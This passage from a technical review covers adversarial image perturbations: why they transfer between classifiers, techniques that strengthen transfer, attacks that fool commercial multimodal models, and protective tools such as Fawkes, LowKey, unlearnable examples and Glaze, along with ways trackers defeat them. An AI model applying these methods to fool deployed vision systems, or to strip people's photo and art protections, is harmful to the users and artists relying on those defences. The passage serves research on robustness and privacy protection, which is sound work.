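Crawford and colleagues also applied flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images perturbed at 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while images with perturbations designed not to transfer went back to the correct label 86% of the time. The classifier had seen the same kinds of change during training, so the test does not show how the perturbations would hold up under stronger processing. Still, the results suggest that if an artist's perturbation transfers, it also has some resistance to mild editing.

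### What the geometry of the data implies

A third explanation makes no assumption about how the classifiers work. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that all images come from a generator g, which turns a list z of d random numbers, each from the standard normal distribution, into an image g(z). They also assume that g is smooth, so that a small change to z makes only a small change to the image:

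‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

where ω is an increasing function. In the simplest case ω(t) = L·t, so the image changes by at most L times as much as z.

The argument rests on a fact about the normal distribution. If a region contains at least half of the probability, nearly all the other points lie within a short distance of it, and this distance doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Suppose now that a classifier gives no single label to more than half of the images. For any image, the images with other labels then make up such a region, so one of them is probably close by. The first theorem makes this exact. The share of images for which a perturbation of length η or less changes the label is at least

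1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2), where s = ω⁻¹(η)

For η = 2L, s is 2 and the bound is 83%. A typical z has length about √d, so if the generator keeps lengths roughly the same (L = 1) and d is 10,000, a perturbation of length 2 is 2% of the length of a typical image.

The theorem on transfer extends this to two classifiers that disagree on at most a fraction δ of the generated images. This is the case, for example, if each of them has an error rate of at most δ/2. No label's share of the images, plus δ, may exceed one half. Then the share of images for which one and the same perturbation of length η or less changes both classifiers' answers is at least

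1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2) − 2δ

The only difference from the bound for one classifier is the term 2δ. One δ covers the images on which the two classifiers disagree before any perturbation. The other arises because the perturbed image has to leave the region where either classifier gives the original label. These regions, added up over all labels, exceed the total for one classifier by at most δ. If both classifiers have an error rate of 2%, then δ is 4% and the bound falls by 8 percentage points, which for s = 3 means from 98.6% to 90.6%.

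The theorem shows that accuracy alone can force two classifiers to share perturbations, however different their designs are. But it only proves that a shared perturbation exists for most images. PGD on the surrogate may not find it, and Nakkiran's method shows that a search can be designed to avoid it. The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that are accurate on real photographs but disagree on images from g.

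### Whether people respond to the same patterns

The weakest assumption is the smooth generator, and Fawzi and colleagues point out the difficulty with it. Their result holds for every classifier, including human vision. If a smooth generator with many dimensions could describe natural images, small perturbations that fool people would therefore exist for most of them. If human vision is robust to such perturbations, no such generator can describe natural images, and the theorem doesn't apply to photographs.

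Some evidence suggests that people can recognize some of the features in a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer had given. For most of the images, they chose correctly well above chance. But they were predicting a machine's mistake, so the result doesn't show that the perturbation changed what they themselves saw. The article also suggests that people may miss the features because human eyesight is limited, or because the features consist of fine detail spread over the whole image.

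The hidden features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that a network's non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur with larger ones people can interpret. Fur texture, for instance, usually occurs on an animal. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues shifted towards another digit's average are a simple example. Some showed a faint trace of the other digit, though anyone could still read the original. If transferable perturbations generally contain fragments of real objects or styles, strengthening them should eventually make those fragments recognizable, and an artist's perceptual budget would then directly limit transfer.

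### Pixels and internal representations

Two networks can give the same answers but represent images differently, and this affects which perturbations transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network that turns an image x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as w·φ(x). A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels has the same effect on both outputs.

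Adding a perturbation δ directly to the representation instead changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the best perturbation for the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times its effect on the first. For H = 512, that is about 4%, and the perturbation is as likely to reduce the second network's error as to increase it.

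Gupta and colleagues found the same difference in ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were computed for, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though some at the first layer transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there. The perturbations were allowed to be large, so the experiment provides little evidence about faint ones.

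An artist can only change pixels, so this result doesn't rule out transfer for protective tools. But many tools choose the pixel changes by their effect on a surrogate's internal representation, for example by moving the image's embedding towards a chosen point. That point need not represent the same thing in a network that arranges its embeddings differently, so whether the protection transfers depends on how similarly the two networks respond to the same pixels.

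*Superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may explain why different models respond similarly to a perturbation. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference stays small on normal images because few features are active at once, but a perturbation can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

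Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks whose features they knew. PGD found perturbations close to those they had calculated from the angles between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer depended on the training data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the inputs were linked in a common pattern, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In networks with enough dimensions to keep all features perpendicular, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial perturbations.

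The arrangement of features only has to match between models up to a rotation, because a rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues, who found that rotating the representation doesn't affect a perturbation of the pixels but makes one added to the representation ineffective.

The evidence is less direct for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compressed the last representation into two dimensions. Interference between classes then predicted how a perturbation affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. The pattern of interference was similar in networks trained from different starting weights, as the explanation requires, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the artificial networks. Stevinson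 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly to test the effect on robustness.

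Superposition and hidden features are compatible explanations. In both, networks respond alike because their training data has the same statistical patterns, so high transfer between networks with similar training data doesn't favor either one. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data itself, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions.

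Some researchers argue that the internal representations of different models are becoming more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that, if so, even perturbations tied to one model's representation could start to transfer widely. But in their own experiments, most such perturbations did not transfer between small classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starts.

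## Methods that make perturbations transfer better

Optimizing a perturbation more thoroughly can make it transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on one ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3 (the surrogate), and tested them on another, Inception-v4 (the target). A single fast-gradient step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of the images and the target on 28.2%. Ten smaller steps, as in projected gradient descent, fooled the surrogate on all of the images but the target on only 22.8%.

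The usual explanation is overfitting. A model that trains too long on too few examples learns their peculiarities instead of the general pattern. Here the image is being optimized instead of a model, and the surrogate is the only training example. The first step follows the broad slope of the surrogate's loss, which other models partly share. Later steps follow finer details specific to the surrogate, and they can end in a small misclassified region, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found inside the region VGG-16 classifies correctly. If this explanation is right, the standard ways to prevent overfitting should also improve transfer, and most of the methods below adapt one of them.

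### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed the direction of each step. Instead of following only the current gradient, they kept a running total g of all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇L(xₖ, y) / ‖∇L(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight. The "clip" operation brings the image back within the perturbation budget. The number μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. The best value was about 1, which adds up all the scaled gradients, so a direction that appears in only one step's gradient has little influence.

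With momentum, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions, which may carry the picture past the pockets. They also mention that steps in the same direction add up instead of cancelling, so the perturbation has a greater Euclidean length under the same limit per pixel. This greater length may explain part of the gain.

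### Resizing, shifting and cropping the picture

People who train classifiers often resize or crop the training images at random so that the network doesn't memorize them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, did the same while computing a perturbation:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(T(xₖ), y)))

At each step, the transformation T has a 50% chance of enlarging the 299 × 299 image to a random size below 330 × 330, then padding it with zeros on random sides to reach 330 × 330. Otherwise, T leaves the image unchanged. With perturbations limited to 15/255, this raised the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum raised it to 63.9%.

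Shifting works on the same principle. One could average the gradients over many slightly shifted copies of the picture, but that takes many calculations. When the input to a convolutional network shifts, its gradient shifts by roughly the same amount, so blurring a single gradient gives nearly the same average:

g = W ∗ ∇L(xₖ, y)

where W is a small grid of weights and ∗ means that each entry of the gradient becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined this with random resizing and four surrogates, and fooled eight defended classifiers 82% of the time on average.

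Cropping has had mixed results. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer methods under the same conditions. One method optimizes the whole picture and a random crop of it towards the same wrong label. It always succeeded on the surrogate, but seven other ordinary classifiers gave that label only 1% to 14% of the time. Another method, which covers the picture with many small regions all aimed at the same label, reached 23% to 73%.

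*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that one of these input changes, random resizing, reduces transfer when the surrogate has been trained for robustness.

### Substitute models and ensembles

In the first experiments on commercial services, as Liu and colleagues recount, Papernot and colleagues (2016) sent images to a service, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a surrogate network, the substitute model, on those labels. Perturbations computed on the substitute then fooled services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind in tests on small datasets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that transfer is high in this case because the training pushes the substitute to resemble the target. An artist can't use this method without knowing which model the imitator will choose.

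Liu and colleagues used several ready-made surrogates instead. For a chosen wrong label t, their method is to

minimize −log( Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ · d(x′, x)

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the label t for the perturbed picture x′, the weights wᵢ add up to one, and d measures the distance from the original. A pocket in one network contributes little to the sum unless the other networks also respond to it.

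They took each of their five classifiers in turn as the target and used the other four as surrogates. Untargeted perturbations cut the target's accuracy to between 0% and 6%, although they were smaller than those computed on a single surrogate. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, compared with at most 4% from one surrogate. They were also larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 brightness steps instead of 23, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations had not helped. On the commercial service Clarifai, the share of targeted images that received a label close to the chosen one rose from 2% to 18%.

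Dong and colleagues found it better to average the surrogates' logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. With momentum and three surrogates, they fooled Inception-v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% to 69.8% when they used each surrogate alone.

### Why a chosen answer transfers less often

An untargeted perturbation only has to move the picture out of the correct label's region, whereas a targeted one has to reach one particular region out of a thousand. Liu and colleagues mapped the region of a chosen label around one of their ensemble perturbations. The four surrogates' regions lined up well. The fifth network's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller, so it was easier to miss.

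In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the most effective input-transformation method fooled the seven other ordinary classifiers 91% to 99% of the time. When it aimed for a chosen label, those classifiers gave that label only 13% to 34% of the time.

Some of the gap in older papers came from stopping too early. Gu and colleagues describe a 2021 review which found that targeted perturbations need many more steps than researchers had allowed, and that a simple loss works much better than the usual one:

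L = −Zₜ(x′)

where Zₜ is the logit of the chosen label. The usual loss has almost nothing left to gain once the surrogate is nearly certain, whereas the logit can keep rising. In tests of this loss, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the success rate between one pair of models rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300. For the most difficult pair, it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

Ten steps were already too many for Dong and colleagues, but 300 steps help here, probably because the longer runs also used momentum, resizing and shifting. The surrogate received a slightly different picture at each step, which probably kept the perturbation from getting stuck in one local optimum.

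### How fair the comparisons are

Papers that propose a new method usually report that it beats earlier ones, often under conditions that favour it. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 methods. It found that several newer ones average the gradient over many altered copies of the picture at each step, but that the papers introducing them had tested random resizing with only one copy. With equal numbers of copies, random resizing beat all the later methods of its kind in the study.

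Wang and colleagues got similar results. The table gives the average attack success rate against four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The surrogates were convolutional networks, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Method | Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fast-gradient step | 1 | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 1 | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 1 | 22.8% |
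| Momentum and shifting | 1 | 18.5% |
| Momentum and resizing | 1 | 40.5% |
| Momentum and several resized copies | 1 | 65.3% |
| Momentum and an ensemble | 4 | 54.4% |

Shifting made transfer worse in this test, although it helped against some defended classifiers. The ensemble did well when any wrong label counted as a success, but when the target had to output a chosen label, the plain ensemble of four convolutional networks succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the transformers. Adding surrogates of one design may therefore help little against a target of another design.

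The perturbation budget also affects transfer. Most of these studies allow 15/255 or 16/255, which leaves visible traces on many pictures. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), most targeted methods have success rates near 0% at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues also found, using five measures, that almost all transfer methods changed pictures more visibly than ordinary projected gradient descent did under the same budget. An artist who wants better transfer may therefore have to accept a more visible change.

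Researchers also make transfer look weaker than it is by mostly using ordinary, undefended classifiers as surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calculates that letting the attacker choose between defended and undefended surrogates would increase the expected loss of accuracy on ImageNet 2.15 times.

### Matching features instead of class scores

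The last layer of a classifier is specific to its list of labels, while the layers before it respond to more general patterns. Feature methods therefore replace the class score with the network's embedding f(x) at some earlier layer. The untargeted form pushes the picture's embedding away from where it started, and the targeted form pulls it towards the embedding of another picture, x_target:

untargeted: maximize d( f(x′), f(x) )

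targeted: minimize d( f(x′), f(x_target) )

For classifiers, the gain depends on which features the method changes. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an early method that weights features by their importance to the correct label fooled the four transformers 24.7% of the time, hardly more than momentum alone. A later method that also separates features that support the label from those that count against it fooled them 73.5% of the time. In the same benchmark, a targeted method that fine-tunes the perturbation in feature space did worse than the simple logit loss on all seven other ordinary classifiers. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that targeted methods that work on features consistently beat those that work on logits.

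Targeted perturbations have had their clearest success against commercial multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. Many of these models process pictures with a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, so openly available encoders can serve as surrogates. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combined several of the remedies above. The attack used five surrogates (three versions of CLIP, the image encoder DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model) and varied the picture's brightness and colour balance during 300 steps. Within a budget of 16/255, the perturbation pulled the embeddings of the whole picture and of groups of patches towards those of the target picture.

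They then asked each commercial model to describe the perturbed picture and the target picture, and had GPT-4o rate how similar the two descriptions were. A rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. Over 1,000 pairs of pictures, the rates in August 2026 were:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
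| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted the attacks best, but none of the five models was safe. The two strongest earlier methods, which Jia and colleagues reran with the same surrogates and budget, succeeded 25% to 32% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models and 55% to 71% on the other two. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%), so newer models are not always harder to fool.

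These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues also tested an earlier method, AdvDiffVLM, which succeeded 11.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test with a threshold of 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 0.0% for the same method on both models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows both complete and partial successes from the models' ordinary browser interfaces. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed panda as a dog. For a picture of a waterbird with a pair of scissors as the target, some descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

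Feature matching also transfers better between similar encoders. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), perturbations computed on one version of CLIP disrupted the matching of pictures and captions in another version about 84% of the time. They did so only 32% to 50% of the time in ALBEF, which has a different design and training method. This matters for Glaze, which applies the targeted form of feature matching to a generator's image encoder, using a version of the artwork in another style as the target.

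## The first protective uses: cloaked faces and images meant to be unlearnable

Researchers first used feature matching as a protection on photographs of faces. In most of the experiments described so far, an attacker perturbs an image to make someone else's classifier fail. Here the photo's owner adds the perturbation, and the opponent is whoever collects the photo to build a model without permission. A face recognition company will eventually want to identify people in new pictures, from a street camera for example, which nobody has perturbed. The protection can only change what the company's system learns or stores from the photos that the person posted earlier.

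### Fawkes

By 2020 the company Clearview.ai had collected more than three billion online photos and trained a model that could recognize millions of people. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, responded with a tool that perturbs a person's photos before they go online. It uses a feature extractor f, a network that turns a picture of a face into an embedding, and works as follows:

1. Take several people from a public dataset and calculate each one's average embedding. Pick the person T whose average lies farthest from the embeddings of the user's photos.
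2. Pair every photo x of the user with a random photo x_T of that person.
3. Find the perturbation δ that solves

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_T)‖ subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < 0.007

DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) measures how different two images look to people. A model trained on the perturbed photos learns to link the user's name with embeddings near T's. When it is given an ordinary photo of the user, the embedding falls where the user's real face belongs, and the model returns the name of whoever else is closest. T doesn't have to be in the tracker's dataset, but someone in it has to be close enough to the user's real embedding. The protection worked 68% of the time when the model was trained to recognize only two people, and over 99% of the time with more than six.

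The protection rate is the share of a user's unperturbed test photos that the model misidentifies. It was 100% when the user and the tracker had the same feature extractor. When the extractors differed, the perturbation only slightly changed the embedding computed by the tracker's extractor. Shan and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on adversarially trained extractors, which raised the rate to 95–100% for every pair of extractors. They also uploaded 50 photos of one co-author to three commercial services and tested each service on 32 others. Perturbations from an ordinary extractor gave a protection rate of 100% on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++. Those from an adversarially trained extractor gave 100% on all three.

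The same paper reports that the protection rate fell below 39% if more than 15% of the user's photos in the training set were unprotected. The user could partly offset this by filling a second account with pictures of somebody else, perturbed towards the user's real embedding, so that the tracker's model learns a different name for the user's face. Blurring, noise and JPEG compression reduced the tracker's accuracy more than the protection, but a tracker with a heavily adversarially trained extractor cut the protection rate to 64%. A more visible perturbation brought it back to 100%. Shan and colleagues said that they were "under no illusion" that the tool was future-proof. Shan later led the work on Glaze, which applies the same idea to paintings.

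### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues objected in *LowKey* (2021) that large face recognition systems don't train on each person they identify. Such a system calculates an embedding for each photo in a gallery of photos with known names, then compares a new photo, called the probe, with the gallery to find the nearest embeddings. The network's weights are already fixed, so protecting gallery photos resembles evasion more than poisoning, although the probe itself is unperturbed.

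LowKey pushes a gallery photo x away from its own original embedding. Leaving out some scaling and the step that crops and aligns the face, it solves

maximize the average over i of [ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

where x′ is the perturbed photo, f₁ to f₄ are four different extractors and G is a slight blur, which makes the perturbation harder to remove by smoothing. LPIPS acts as a penalty here instead of a fixed budget, and α sets its weight.

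The main test used photos of 530 celebrities, with every gallery photo protected for 100 of them. For Amazon's service, the gallery also contained a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service matched a probe photo to the right person.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, first match | Amazon, top 50 matches | Microsoft, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
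| Protected with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Protected with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The top-50 column matters because police can work through a list of suspects. Fawkes gave far less protection here than the 100% that Shan and colleagues had measured on the same two services. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the earlier test had a gallery of only 50 images. Their own test also used the released software, whose first version later proved to transfer badly.

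### Making a picture useless for training

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, aimed at a more general protection, one that would stop a classifier from learning anything useful from a picture of any kind. Their perturbation, error-minimizing noise, solves

minimize over θ the average of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The program trains a surrogate with weights θ for a few steps, then uses projected gradient descent to change every image so that its loss falls, and repeats both steps until the surrogate makes almost no errors. Training changes a network's weights only to lower the loss, so if the perturbation is enough to predict the label, the network can reach a low loss without learning what the picture shows.

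When noise limited to 8/255 was added to all of the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 trained on them classified 19.9% of ordinary test images correctly, down from 94.8%. The noise transferred to other architectures, whose accuracy was between 18.9% and 29.0%. Using one shared perturbation for all images of a class lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy further, to 16.4%.

Protecting only part of the data gives a very different result. When 80% of the images had their own perturbations, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a network trained only on the other 20%. The protected images contributed very little, but the network still learned the same classes from the unprotected ones. In a test on faces, Huang and colleagues protected 50 people out of 10,575. The network recognized them 16% of the time and the others 86%. It could still tell fairly well whether two photos showed the same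 protected person, which is all a gallery search requires, because it had learned from the unprotected people's photos how to compare faces.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used noise that raises the loss instead of lowering it. They computed ordinary adversarial perturbations on a surrogate trained on clean images and left the correct labels in place, a kind of poisoning that Nakkiran had suggested in 2019. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified 6.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, perturbing every image towards any wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while perturbing each class's images towards one fixed wrong class lowered it to 1.45%.

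Error-maximizing noise teaches the network to associate one class's hidden features with another class's label. To test this, Fowl and colleagues relabelled the perturbed images with the classes the surrogate predicted for them, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. Huang and colleagues had found this noise ineffective when each image had its own perturbation. They ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent, while Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and varied the images during the search, which may explain the different results.

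### The opponent who moves second

The experiments above all fix the training method in advance. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), the tracker collects the protected photos, then decides what to do with them. The tests again used the 530 celebrities. In each test, one person protected all of their online photos, and the tracker matched new photos by nearest embedding. Against an ordinary extractor, Fawkes and LowKey raised the error rate, averaged over 20 people, from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

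The first kind of tracker adapts to the tools, which anyone can download or use online. This tracker runs them on a public collection of faces, then fine-tunes the extractor on the original and perturbed versions of each photo, both labeled with the correct name. The extractor learns to give the two versions similar embeddings. After the extractor was trained on photos from 265 people, its error rate for other people who used the tools fell to that of an average user. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations stay fixed once the photos are online.

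An adaptive tracker can also look for protected photos and discard them. A small detector trained on photos of 25 people found 99.8% of the protected photos of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were protected. Detection could be less reliable on an unfamiliar tool. A detector trained on LowKey photos caught only 43.9% of the photos protected with Fawkes, although one trained on Fawkes photos caught 99.8% of those protected with LowKey.

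The other tracker knows nothing about the tools and waits for a better model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the extractor used to compute its cloaks. The April 2021 update had a 100% protection rate against its new surrogate and transferred to several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but gave little protection against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. That model's error rate on LowKey photos was 16%, about twice its rate on unprotected ones.

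Updating Fawkes doesn't protect people who used an old version, because their old photos are enough to identify them. When half of a person's photos carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the extractor that the new version had completely defeated made only 6% errors.

The general argument applies to any tool. Once a tracker has copied a photo, its owner can't change the perturbation, but the tracker can try any training method, including ones invented later, until one works. Perturbing next year's photos more strongly doesn't help, because the tracker can ignore them and keep using the old ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race and that people need laws instead. Hönig and colleagues apply the argument to art. People do have the advantage if they disguise themselves at the moment of recognition, because the tracker then has to choose its model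 first.

The argument has three premises:

- The tracker keeps the photos, and they stay useful.
- Some later method resists the old perturbation.
- The tracker adopts that method.

For faces the first premise is strong, since a model trained on someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. There is less evidence for the second. In a separate test, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 using four classifiers available in 2015. The perturbations cut the accuracy of a December 2015 network from 76% to 8%, and that of an October 2020 network from 83% to 57%. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly ineffective on later models, but a loss of 26 percentage points means some protection remained after five years.

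The third premise fails if the tracker doesn't mind missing a few people. Shan and colleagues had assumed a tracker who wants to cover as many people as possible and won't go to great lengths over any one of them. If few people protect their photos, such a tracker has little reason to retrain an extractor, especially if retraining lowers its accuracy for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that the tracker can keep its most accurate model and use a robust one only when the first finds no close match, an approach that preserved accuracy in their tests. But somebody still has to build that system, while waiting takes no such effort if the tracker upgrades its model anyway.

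It matters less that the tracker can't tell which photos are protected, because an extractor trained on both protected and unprotected versions treats them alike. The tracker does need access to the tool, or to one like it. A tool that added secret randomness for each user might prevent this kind of adaptation, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call its design an open problem. Such a tool would still be vulnerable to a tracker who waits for better facial recognition models.

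Even a perfect tool would come too late for many people. In the tests, a single unprotected photo greatly reduced the protection, and a tracker can limit its gallery to photos posted before the first tools came out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security. This mainly harms people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline, since those who would have posted anyway lose much less by using the tool.

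### How unlearnable examples have held up

Adversarial training was the first effective countermeasure to unlearnable images. The original image is within the perturbation budget of the protected one, so a network trained to classify every image within that budget correctly must also learn to classify the original. Adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79% against error-minimizing noise and to 83% against error-maximizing noise. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) found that it worked against six kinds of poisoning and gave a theoretical justification.

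*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered with noise that minimizes the loss of adversarial training, which adds a third level to the optimization. Simpler processing then began to defeat the protection. Gaussian smoothing had barely helped against the error-maximizing noise, leaving accuracy at 11.9%. But *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that existing methods that perturb images in a single domain fail against both purification with diffusion models and image shortcut squeezing, a compression method.

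Two attempts at guarantees show how hard it is to rule out every opponent. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, calculate an upper limit on the accuracy that a classifier trained on protected data can reach. They train a surrogate on the data, add random normal noise of standard deviation σ to its weights many times, and record the accuracy of each altered network on clean images. For networks whose weights are centred up to a distance η from the surrogate's, the limit is the accuracy at the quantile

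q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and q is the probability with which the limit should hold. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, q̄ is about 0.989, so the limit is close to the best accuracy among all the altered networks. It holds only for networks drawn from this neighbourhood, and an opponent can train one with very different weights. Even nearby networks can be accurate. The same paper took a classifier trained on error-minimizing noise and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, allowing only small changes to the weights. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%.

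Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, instead try to make the data itself ambiguous. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

If a certain picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, any classifier will be wrong about it at least 30% of the time. The method estimates these probabilities from the labels of similar training images and shifts the images, within the budget, to where the labels are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed set never falls below its starting value. The proof does not cover a trained network's accuracy on ordinary photos, which they measured separately. A network trained on an unperturbed half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% accuracy.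 Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised this to 92.5%, while adding it with the new perturbations lowered it to 69.7%. The new perturbations therefore work better than error-minimizing noise on mixed data, but a trainer who could detect the protected half could discard it and return to 91.2%.

Most of this work also assumes that the opponent trains a network from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, as people usually do in practice. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.8% accuracy when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, 74.5% with the robust version of the noise, and 84.1% on clean images. The protection gradually returned as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones. They suggest that a pretrained network already has features for the real content and can link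 these to the labels instead of relying on the perturbation.

To fix this, they compute the noise on a pretrained surrogate and make it override the picture. They repeatedly train the surrogate on images carrying their own class's noise, then adjust the noise so that an image carrying another class's noise gets that other class's label. This lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4%. On the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy with the same design was still 20.8%, compared with 55.7% on clean images. These results are for classifiers, but an imitator who personalizes an image generator also starts from a pretrained model.

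## Protection that shifts what the image encoder sees: Glaze, Mist and Nightshade

In 2022, artists who knew of Fawkes began asking its makers whether it could also protect their style from image generators, and according to Scientific American, the makers initially said no. A face recognition network keeps mainly what distinguishes one person from another. A generator's image encoder has to keep everything the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, including objects, their positions, colours and style, so shifting its output by the same amount takes a larger perturbation.

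In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) tested this by running Fawkes on a generator's image encoder, with a random artwork by another artist as the target. Artists judged the protection successful only 41.0% of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute this to Fawkes using much of its perturbation budget to change shapes and positions, which is unnecessary for protecting style. Their tool, Glaze, instead uses a target that differs from the artwork mainly in style.

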